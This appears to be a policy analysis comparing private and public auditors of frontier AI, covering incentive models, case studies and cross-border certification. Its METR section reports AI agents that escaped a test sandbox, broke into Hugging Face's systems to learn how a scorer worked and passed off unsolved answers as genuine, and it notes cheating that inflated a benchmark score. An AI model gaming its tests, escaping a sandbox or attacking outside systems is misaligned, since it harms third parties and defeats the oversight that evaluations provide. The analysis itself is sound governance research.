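If a public rule displaces private evaluators, buyers lose out only if those evaluators did better work than their replacements. Good work requires the skill to find dangerous behaviour and the speed to report it before the developer replaces the model. It also requires accuracy, independence from the developer, and access to the developer's systems and records.

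No controlled comparison of private and government testers on the same frontier model seems to exist. The best evidence comes from Indian factories and American hospitals, where someone checked what the auditors had reported.

### The case for private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine frontier developers while a public body supervises the auditors. They doubt that governments alone have the expertise, staff and agility to keep standards high. The auditors would choose their own measures, whereas a weaker audit would only confirm tests the company had selected. Larch could correct factual errors in a draft report on Heron but couldn't influence its conclusions.

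Several of the paper's authors are employed by organisations that could get this work, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. But the paper also calls for rules that would restrict those organisations, namely compulsory disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

In his June essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball adds that frontier audits may have to run continuously, with AI doing some of the work, and that government agencies rarely invent such methods. He concedes that private auditors would at first check companies against safety frameworks the companies wrote themselves. He answers that the companies currently know most about writing these frameworks, and that auditors working inside the companies would soon learn how to improve them. Starting with the companies' own frameworks may be the only practical option, but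 it means a hospital could read an entirely accurate early audit of Larch's compliance and still not know whether Larch's framework is any good.

Ball's argument about pay is harder to answer. The main US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, and Britain's AISI advertised technical jobs that year at up to about £145,000. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more. A private auditor can try to match those salaries if its donors or clients will fund them.

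| | METR | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25 technical, seven operations | More than 100 technical | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Pay | METR decides | Up to about £145,000 in 2025 adverts | Federal scales, mostly below $200,000 |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |

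AISI has about four times as many technical staff as METR despite limits on its pay, so low salaries don't prevent a government from building a skilled team. The gap between the British and American institutes is at least as striking as the one between public and private testers.

Politics can also slow government testing. Ball cites reports that CAISI's staff spent much of the spring crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model under a stop-work order. A private evaluator wouldn't face that risk, but it has to wait for the developer to give it access.

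### The case for public testers

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who audits nine high-risk fields, mostly in the United States, including aviation, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. It summarises the typical strengths and weaknesses of four kinds of auditor.

| Who audits | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
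| Public body | Under public scrutiny | Inflexible | Grows if the public cares about the issue | Security clearances and legal powers |
| Private auditor chosen by government | Good work wins the next contract | Slow tendering | Specialised experts | Depends on clearance |
| Private auditor chosen by the company | Leniency wins the next contract | Flexible | Specialised experts | Depends on clearance |
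| The company's own staff | Serve the company's interests | Available at once | Know the product | Full |

Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

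Stein and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the work on AI. Public bodies would take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to some or all of a model's internal workings. Private firms could audit a company's management and security, and run "black-box" tests, in which the tester sees only the model's output. If the government followed this advice, METR and Apollo could lose some of their most demanding work, but accountants and security firms would lose little.

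The recommendation depends on the paper's stated assumption that an audit system works well when its auditors suit the conditions in the industry. The paper didn't measure how well any of the nine systems work, so it can show who usually audits dangerous industries but not who does it best. Formal responsibility also doesn't always show who does the work. The US aviation regulator was in charge of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees.

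The paper estimates that a public body in the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff for this role. CAISI is much smaller than that.

Public bodies can also act on what they find. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argues in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that a private body has no power to stop a reckless release, and that the prospect of a lawsuit years later won't deter developers who expect their technology to transform the world. He also fears that a government will stop trying to understand AI if it hands over the testing. He would accept private auditing only alongside serious investment in the state's own expertise. Britain's experience partly supports his view, since AISI relied on private partners from the start and still built its own teams.

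### What METR could and couldn't see

The terms of METR's access have varied between jobs. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than it had in earlier evaluations.

A month later, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under tighter conditions. OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't tell whether the approval process changed the post's contents.

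The evaluation also shows how uncertain an expert measurement can be. METR estimates the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable. A government laboratory using the same tasks would have had the same difficulty.

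In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff.

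They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers to the test without solving its problems, which many press reports had missed. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass the answers off as genuine. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only. The activity leading to the breach had begun in May, so METR could describe how the agents behaved during the attack but had much less evidence to explain why. It has since called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder reports that these would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's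 planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

A government institute that tests models only when developers invite it could face the same limits on access as private auditors. The European Commission is in a stronger position because the EU's AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Private evaluators could serve as those experts and get better access than they can negotiate on their own.

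Outside evaluators have also made mistakes of their own, and in 2026 misconfigured tests let models reach real organisations' systems.

### Private auditors in Gujarat

The most useful experiment on private auditors took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many factories there must hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, the factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state's regulator.

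The experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers later repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters.

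Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, with the same people and skills. They reported more honestly when they were assigned to a factory than when the factory hired them and their income depended on pleasing it. The factories got all the changes together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements.

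In a companion experiment, the regulator doubled its inspections of a randomly chosen group of factories, but those factories became only slightly more likely to comply. The regulator's inspectors had already been concentrating on the worst offenders, and the extra random visits found fewer serious violations. So in Gujarat, fixing private auditors' incentives seems to have achieved more than sending out more public inspectors. But honest audits mattered to factories only because the regulator could punish them.

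Such a system would be harder to run for frontier AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney twice, but no instrument shows whether Heron would deceive its users in a situation that no tester has thought of. A second team could still detect dishonest reporting, the main failure in Gujarat, by repeating an auditor's tests on the same version of Heron.

### Private inspectors in American hospitals

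American hospitals allow a comparison of private and public inspectors. To receive money from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, a hospital must meet federal standards. It can show that it does by having a state agency inspect it or by paying a private accreditor, and most hospitals choose an accreditor. The largest is the Joint Commission.

The federal government checks the accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the private inspection. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office examined the results for 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the Joint Commission missed those deficiencies at 123 of those 157 hospitals (78%).

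The comparison is weaker evidence in favor of the public inspectors than it looks, because a hospital can change in 60 days and the two inspections didn't use identical methods. It also treats the state inspectors as correct, so it couldn't reveal problems that only the accreditor found.

In a 2018 BMJ study, Lam and colleagues compared patient deaths at about 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at privately accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals inspected by state agencies, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Among surgical patients, the rate was 2.4% in both groups. The two groups of hospitals also differed in other ways, so these results can't establish which inspections were better. But there was no sign that patients fared worse at the privately accredited hospitals.

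The government could calculate that 78% figure only because it still had its own inspectors. A country that left all frontier testing to private firms would have no comparable way to find out how much those firms missed.

### When does it pay a private regulator to be careful?

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could pay private AI regulators to look hard for problems. The government sets the payments, then each regulator decides whether to invest in good staff and tools. AI companies see that choice before deciding whether to develop their systems safely or skip precautions to move faster.

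A careful regulator spends 1 more than a careless one and has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless one has no chance. The government offers a payment of 1.2 under one of two schemes. A "bounty" pays the regulator only for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant" scheme pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that lets an unsafe company through.

These are the regulator's average profits:

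| What the companies do | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always develop safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never develop safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Develop safely only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because careful regulators deter companies from cutting corners and then have nobody to catch. The regulators stop investing in careful oversight, and the companies cut corners again. Under the vigilant scheme, a regulator earns 0.2 for keeping such companies safe and nothing for being careless.

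For companies that respond in this way, being careful pays if

g > c ÷ (1 − p²)

where g is the government's payment, c is the extra cost of being careful and p is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company. The chance is squared because two companies compete in the model and the regulator has to catch both. With c at 1 and p at zero, any payment above 1 is enough. If a careless regulator caught half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, and 1.2 would no longer work.

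The table also shows where the vigilant scheme fails. If companies always behave safely, careless regulators earn more than careful ones, so regulators gradually become complacent. If companies never behave safely, the payment is too small to make careful work worthwhile.

Bova and colleagues also compared private regulators with a government that inspects companies itself. With the same 60% detection rate, the government deterred more unsafe behaviour. It also slowed companies down where society would have gained from faster progress, whereas private regulators stopped investing in those cases because it wasn't profitable. On balance, Bova and colleagues favour the private market, but they assume that a government regulator can't ease off, although real agencies often do. They also find that excessive regulation matters much less when AI could do great harm to outsiders, so their main argument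 for private regulators is weak for the most dangerous models.

The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than the frontier market could support, and the paper describes its evidence as tentative. The vigilant scheme still shows why a government needs capable testers of its own, because it can take back a payment only if it finds out what the private regulator missed. The government would also need them to carry out the FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke a verifier's licence after a missed danger.

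### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An embedded evaluator could watch Larch train Heron instead of waiting for the finished model. This would be especially useful for the audits of recursive self-improvement in Trahan's revised bill, because much of that activity happens before release.

The promises left many terms open. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month asking companies to give evaluators full control over what they publish and the same access as the companies' own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They also wanted each company to admit several evaluation groups. California's governor asked a panel of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators.

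METR has continued to work with developers, but on separate projects rather than as a permanent presence. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, dated 22 September, and a second round of company risk assessments from August to October. The stays inside companies that METR has described lasted three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI.

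The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had inspectors permanently stationed at American nuclear plants for decades. It normally keeps at least two at each site and moves them after a maximum of seven years, partly so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review by David Beim, a finance professor, found that they had often been too deferential. Those examiners were public employees whom no bank could fire, so a private evaluator on a renewable contract would probably be under more pressure to defer.

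### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on a registry of evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must watch what they say about a company if they hope to work there again. Unpaid evaluators can face this pressure too. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation does its risk assessments without payment, yet a developer that disliked its conclusions could stop inviting it.

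Government assignment of auditors is the remedy with the best evidence, which comes from Gujarat. If an agency assigned an auditor to Larch for three years, Larch couldn't replace it with a more lenient one. The agency would have fewer auditors to choose from than the Indian regulator did, because a market with six developers may support only two or three, and perhaps only one of them would understand biological weapons. Assignment would also give officials some power over the auditor. An administration that wanted a favourable report on a national champion could pick the auditor most likely to write one.

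Another proposal, from Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, is for companies and governments to pay evaluators through a common fund. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. She compares the present arrangement with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. If each of six developers paid $4 million a year, the fund would match the $24 million audit market in the earlier example, and no company would directly pay the auditor judging it. But if Larch could still choose its auditor, that auditor would still want to please Larch. Pooled fees need to be combined with government assignment of auditors and a legal right of access.

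Lawmakers could instead make auditors liable for what they miss. Suppose a careless audit costs $400,000 and a thorough one $1.2 million, so an auditor saves $800,000 by being careless. If the government has a 10% chance of discovering a missed danger, the penalty has to exceed $8 million to make careful work cheaper. If better public testing raises that chance to 25%, a penalty of just over $3.2 million is enough. An auditor making $1.2 million a year might not survive either penalty. Unlimited liability for a catastrophe would be worse, since only a firm with little to lose would accept the work. Insurance costs could also drive out careful firms, as they did some small accountancy firms after Enron. A fixed penalty or the loss of a licence seems more workable, as long as the government can detect careless audits.

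The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should not select and pay their verifiers. It objects to the approach in the FRONTIER Act and in Connecticut's new pilot, under which the state may approve up to five verifiers whose certificates would help developers in court. It favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money. The insurer would therefore want an accurate assessment, and could hire METR or Apollo to provide one.

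This improves on a verifier that risks only its reputation, but it works less well for the largest dangers because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. Suppose Heron has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and the policy covers $1 billion. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. The government could require a higher limit, but insurers might not be willing to sell one.

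The United States requires each large nuclear plant to carry about $500 million in private liability insurance. After a serious accident, all the operators together fund a much larger layer of coverage. The insurers send their own engineers to inspect the plants, and the government has kept its resident inspectors there too.

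## Can private certificates be accepted across buyers and countries where public licences are not?

A frontier developer could face many more checks than a nuclear plant, because it sells the same model in many countries. If ten governments each required their own $2 million audit of Heron, Larch would pay $20 million before any insurer or customer asked for another. A single audit that all ten accepted would save Larch $18 million.

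Fungibility is the degree to which people accept one body's certificate in place of another's. A certificate can be fungible in one respect but not in others. For example, a hospital might treat two auditors' certificates as interchangeable, while a regulator in Japan might not accept an audit done in Britain. A report that satisfies a buyer may also be of little use to an insurer, a court or a regulator.

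### How accreditation carries a certificate abroad

The most developed arrangement for AI covers ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI inside a company. Each organisation in the arrangement is accountable to another.

| Organisation under review | Reviewer | Standard it has to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A developer such as Larch | A certifier such as BSI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The certifier | A national accreditation body such as UKAS | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
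| The accreditation body | Accreditation bodies from other countries | ISO/IEC 17011 |

The newest of these, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), came out in July 2025. It covers certifiers' conflicts of interest, their auditors' technical competence and their surveillance of clients after certification. Its binding rules on audit time should make it harder for a certifier to undercut its rivals by spending fewer days on an audit.

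The last row of the table shows what allows a certificate to be accepted in other countries. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran an agreement among national accreditation bodies. According to IAF, a body could join only after its peers had evaluated it, and then had to recognise certificates from certifiers accredited by any other member, within the agreed scope. On 1 January 2026, a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over this agreement and a similar one for laboratories. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* summarises the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

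Cross-border recognition does not yet fully extend to AI certificates. IAF's *Scopes* distinguishes between certificates that are "equally reliable", because the certifiers meet the same standard, and certificates that are "equivalent", because the certifiers' clients do too. IAF's last list before it closed puts ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, in the second category, but not ISO/IEC 42001. Global ACI may have added it since. Under the old list, a hospital had formal grounds to trust a foreign certifier's competence, but not to treat its AI certificate as equivalent to a local one.

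BSI's accreditations also suggest that one isn't enough. In November 2025, BSI announced that it was the first certifier UKAS had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2025), though CEPA dates the accreditation to January 2026. It already had Dutch accreditation. In March 2026 it added an American one, which it said would give the US market confidence (BSI, 2026). A certifier has little reason to pay for three accreditations if customers everywhere accept the first. BSI can afford them, but a specialist with 16 staff might have to choose one country.

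Replacing one certifier with another is easier. UKAS listed seven certifiers close to accreditation in its first group, including BSI, Intertek and Schellman, and 12 more behind them. Larch could switch between them, and most buyers would regard the new certificate as the same. Buyers do need to check that the certifier is accredited. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) quotes the head of Canada's first accredited certifier warning about cheap certificates from firms that nobody has checked. He competes with those firms, but the warning is reasonable.

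### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Suppose a developer, Larch, finds that its model Heron can break into hospital networks. To satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, Larch has to assess the risk, put somebody in charge of it, record its decisions and monitor what happens. A certifier can confirm all of this without measuring how good Heron is at hacking or deciding whether Larch should release it. Two developers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one sold a far more dangerous model.

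CEPA points out that Anthropic's certificate doesn't rule out misuse of its Claude models. The certificates held by Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business cover only parts of their AI operations, so a buyer also has to check that the product it wants is included.

The standard is deliberately general so that hospitals, banks and software companies can all use it. Canada's accreditation body ran a pilot in which assessors examined individual AI products as well as companies' management. According to Sartoretto, the body concluded that in riskier settings certifiers should add a scheme with testable criteria and sampling rules, as they do in food safety.

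Nobody has agreed on such a scheme for dangerous capabilities in frontier models. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. If two evaluators counted it differently, a buyer couldn't use one result in place of the other, however competent both were. Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 as the first set of standards for frontier evaluations. Among other things, it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, which helps a buyer decide whom to trust but doesn't ensure that different evaluators' tests are comparable.

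The AI certificate that crosses borders most easily therefore covers little of what worries governments about frontier models.

### One audit for five regulators

Private auditors can serve several governments at once, as they do for medical devices. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), a manufacturer hires a recognised auditing organisation, usually a private company such as BSI or one of the German TÜV firms. The auditor checks how the manufacturer designs, makes and monitors its devices against ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, and the legal requirements of each country involved. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists five members, the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The European Union, Britain, Singapore and the World Health Organization are observers.

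*MDSAP updates and possible requirement Brazil* (Levy, Pilgrim and Loh, 2026) explains that an audit under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) has to cover every member country where the manufacturer sells its devices. The manufacturer therefore can't leave out a country to avoid its rules. The auditor grades each failure it finds from 1 to 5 and has to tell the regulators about the most serious ones within days. Each regulator then decides what to do with the report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, accepts it in place of a routine inspection but can still send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem.

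The programme has done far better than the FDA's earlier scheme for private inspections. Levy and colleagues report that 7,357 facilities took part by June 2025, up from 7,060 a year earlier. One visit now replaces several, which gives manufacturers a reason to pay for it. But Canada has also required the audit since 2019 for the sale of all but the lowest-risk devices, and it is unknown how many manufacturers would have joined without that rule.

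The programme's MDSAP application form limits membership to government regulators with legal power over the sale or use of devices, and a regulator must spend three consecutive years as an affiliate before it can become an observer. Other countries can use the results sooner. For example, Malaysia's regulator began accepting the programme's certificates and reports in applications for new devices in September 2025, according to MDA's *Malaysia is now MDSAP Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) member* (2025). MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026) says that Britain and South Korea want to become full members.

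A similar programme for frontier AI would suit Larch well. The regulators would agree on who may audit, the auditor would check compliance with each country's rules in one visit, and each government would keep the power to refuse Heron. But auditors in the device programme examine factories and paperwork, for which an international standard existed years before the programme began. The member regulators still decide separately whether a particular pacemaker is safe.

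### Would other countries trust a private auditor more?

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that a private body is more likely to win acceptance abroad than an American agency, because it isn't tied to the US government's changing politics and foreign policy. He hopes such acceptance would reduce the growing number of rules that American developers face in places such as the European Union. His worry about politics is justified, because a European regulator that watched the White House remove the head of CAISI after four days might well hesitate to rely on the centre's findings.

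But under Ball's own plan, the US government would license the auditors. An administration could put pressure on an auditor by threatening to revoke its licence, and foreign regulators would know that. Government testers are also sometimes credible abroad. For example, American developers let Britain's AISI test their models, and they publish its findings in their system cards.

Hadfield and Freedman suggest a network of governments that trust one another's licences. A country could let Heron in if a verifier licensed anywhere in the network had checked it. They think this would particularly help countries that can't afford to regulate frontier AI themselves. Kenya, for example, could rely on a verifier that Canada had licensed. The network would also save Larch money, and governments wouldn't each have to find their own experts, who are scarce.

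The network would have to deal with governments whose licences are too easy to get. If a verifier needs only one licence, it can apply wherever the requirements are lowest. European medical device certifiers needed a designation from only one EU country to work in all of them. In 2012 undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* presented certifiers with the design of a fictional hip implant with dangerous flaws, and one in Slovakia was prepared to approve it.

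In both proposals, a private certificate gives access to a foreign market only after that country's government agrees to recognise it. Mutual recognition among Global ACI's members doesn't bind their governments, so *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (April 2026) asked regulators to write Global ACI's mutual recognition agreement into their rules and supplied a model clause. Companies advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to European customers, for example, but certification gives them no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the European Commission hasn't recognised the standard for that purpose.

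Private certificates do have the clear advantage that buyers can start accepting them without government action. A bank in Singapore can accept a British auditor's report on Heron tomorrow if the bank's risk managers are satisfied.

### One report for a buyer, an insurer and a court

The bank, its insurer and a judge would look for different things in that report.

| User | What it wants to know about Heron | What could make the report unsuitable |
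|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Whether it works safely for the buyer's purpose | The auditor tested a different version or use |
| Insurer | How often it will cause losses, and how large | The report gives a pass without any probabilities |
| Court | Whether Larch took reasonable care at the time | The auditor lacks the licence that the law requires |
| Regulator | Whether Larch and Heron meet the legal requirements | The auditor used another country's standard |

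Ball expects regulated businesses to avoid developers without a certificate and those developers to struggle to find insurance, with each effect reinforcing the other. That seems plausible if a government has endorsed the certificate. But insurers would still need to use the findings to set a price, and a pass without further detail gives them little information for doing so.

Courts are the least flexible users of certificates. The Ohio bill would help a developer that had submitted to verification by a licensed body. Whether a body licensed in California or Canada would count depends on the wording of the law, so Larch couldn't assume that a report its customers accepted would protect it in Ohio.

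Confidentiality is another difficulty, because an insurer may price insurance for Heron using a report that leaves out its worst weakness. Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders receive a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases regulators see everything. This is sensible, since a full report might help criminals attack Larch.

### Public licences can cross borders too

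Governments routinely accept pilot licences issued by other governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards and audits each country's oversight of its airlines, but it doesn't license pilots or airlines. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how national governments enforce ICAO's standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short. Chinese law recognises foreign crew licences that meet ICAO's minimum.

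Trager and colleagues propose the same approach for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, and each country's regulator would license its own developers. If the organization certified both the United States and Japan, Larch's American licence would be good evidence in Japan that Heron met the common minimum. Participating countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

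This has an advantage over a travelling private auditor. Larch's own regulator would handle its secrets, so the United States wouldn't have to give foreign inspectors access to Heron's weights. Private evaluators could still find work under the plan, because a developer could have a third party assess its model for the licence.

The proposal depends on a consensus among governments about minimum standards, which is difficult to reach, and three years after its publication the organization it calls for does not exist. Trager and colleagues also concede that if a major market left the strongest version of the agreement, others might follow.

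Recognition can also fail suddenly. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and then the EU grounded the aircraft while the American regulator that had certified it still considered it safe to fly. A private certificate could lose recognition just as suddenly after an accident.

Public licences can therefore be as widely accepted across buyers and countries as private certificates, when governments have set up arrangements for recognising them. For frontier AI, governments have not done this for either licences or certificates, and private certificates are easier to use across borders only because buyers can accept them without waiting for a treaty.

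### When clients can choose the most lenient certifier

Interchangeable certificates save money, but they also let a client choose the most lenient auditor without risking that its certificate will be rejected. Suppose two auditors each charge Larch $2 million. The strict one has a 20% chance of finding a problem that delays Heron at a cost of $50 million, and the lenient one has a 5% chance. Choosing the lenient auditor lowers Larch's expected delay cost from $10 million to $2.5 million.

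| | Fee | Expected cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict auditor | $2 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Lenient auditor | $2 million | $2.5 million | $4.5 million |

If every buyer and regulator treats the certificates alike, Larch saves $7.5 million on average by hiring the lenient auditor. The strict auditor would cost Larch more even if it charged nothing. Larch would hire it only if its reputation were worth more to Larch than the difference, or if Larch wanted to learn about the problem for its own reasons.

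Under a 2009 EU directive, biofuel counts towards renewable energy targets only if it meets sustainability requirements, for instance that nobody cleared rainforest to grow the crop. Producers can prove this with a certificate from a private scheme that the European Commission recognises. Member states then have to accept the certificate and can't ask the supplier for further evidence on the points it covers. This made the certificates almost completely interchangeable across the EU.

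In 2016 the European Court of Auditors found that the system wasn't fully reliable. The Commission had recognised schemes based largely on their documents and didn't supervise how they worked afterwards. It hadn't required them to check for conflicts over land or forced labour. Some schemes couldn't show that the used cooking oil they certified was really waste, and in other schemes a few companies dominated the governance.

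Producers also had little reason to pay for a scheme stricter than the EU's minimum, because the EU gave no extra credit for exceeding it, and few did. The Roundtable on Sustainable Biofuels, which required more than the law did on social and environmental matters, attracted far fewer clients than ISCC, a scheme backed by the German government. ISCC had also started early and covered many kinds of crop, and it was stricter than some of its rivals, so producers were not all choosing the weakest standard.

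Credit ratings show how a certifier can prosper even if buyers learn little from its certificates. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to use ratings from recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers needed. Other rules followed, and many funds and insurers could hold a bond freely only if it had a good rating. Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that the agencies were by then selling "regulatory licenses". A bond issuer paid for the rating because it let investors buy the bond, whether or not the rating gave them any new information.

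Partnoy's argument can explain why the agencies kept their customers after missing large failures, but it doesn't show that ratings were worthless. Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds did broadly separate safer companies from riskier ones. The worst failures before 2008 involved new, complicated mortgage securities, for which a few banks repeatedly bought ratings. Frontier AI looks more like that market than the corporate bond market.

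Competition between rating agencies didn't solve the problem. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, the third large agency, gained market share, its two older rivals gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Licensing more AI auditors could have the same effect if developers choose among them and every pass has the same legal effect. A safe harbour for certified developers would make certification a regulatory licence in Partnoy's sense, and auditors could earn a good living from selling it even if their audits found nothing.

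Accreditation offers some protection because an accreditation body can watch a certifier at work and withdraw its recognition. Such bodies are better at catching missing records or unqualified auditors than overly lenient judgements.

### Could graded certificates help?

A strict auditor's certificate would be more valuable to buyers if it showed how thorough the audit had been. The AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* would show this. Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

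| Level | What the auditor gets | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months, access to several versions of a model and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that are hard to bring out |
| 2 | Several months, internal safety documents, interviews and samples of training records | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
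| 3 | Years of monitoring, with power to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous checks of hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Each user could then ask for the level it needs. A hospital that wants Heron to draft letters might accept level 1, while an insurer covering a power company might insist on level 2. Level 4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side assumes that the other may cheat. A report at a higher level could replace one at a lower level if it covered the same model and risks, so Larch could pay for one level 2 audit and use it wherever somebody asked for level 1.

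The levels measure how confident an auditor is in its conclusion, not how safe the developer is. A level 3 audit could show with little doubt that Larch's safeguards are terrible, so a buyer has to read the finding as well as the level. Larch could still look for the most lenient auditor within a level, though the paper proposes making this harder at higher levels. At level 3, someone other than the developer must pay the auditor, and an oversight body sees the full report and can inspect the audit.

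Computer security has used graded certificates for decades. About 30 countries have agreed to recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, which cover products such as firewalls and operating systems. Private laboratories do much of the testing under national schemes, at levels from 1 to 7. Members of the agreement used to recognise certificates up to level 4, but since 2014 they have had to accept them only up to level 2, unless the product follows a test specification that members wrote together. A smaller group of European countries recognises one another's certificates at higher levels.

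Governments accepted foreign certificates when little depended on them, but relied only on themselves and close partners for the more demanding ones. If they treat AI the same way, a level 1 certificate for Heron could be useful in dozens of countries. An audit thorough enough to detect a secret training run would be harder to use abroad, because a government worried about secret training would probably want its own people present at the audit.
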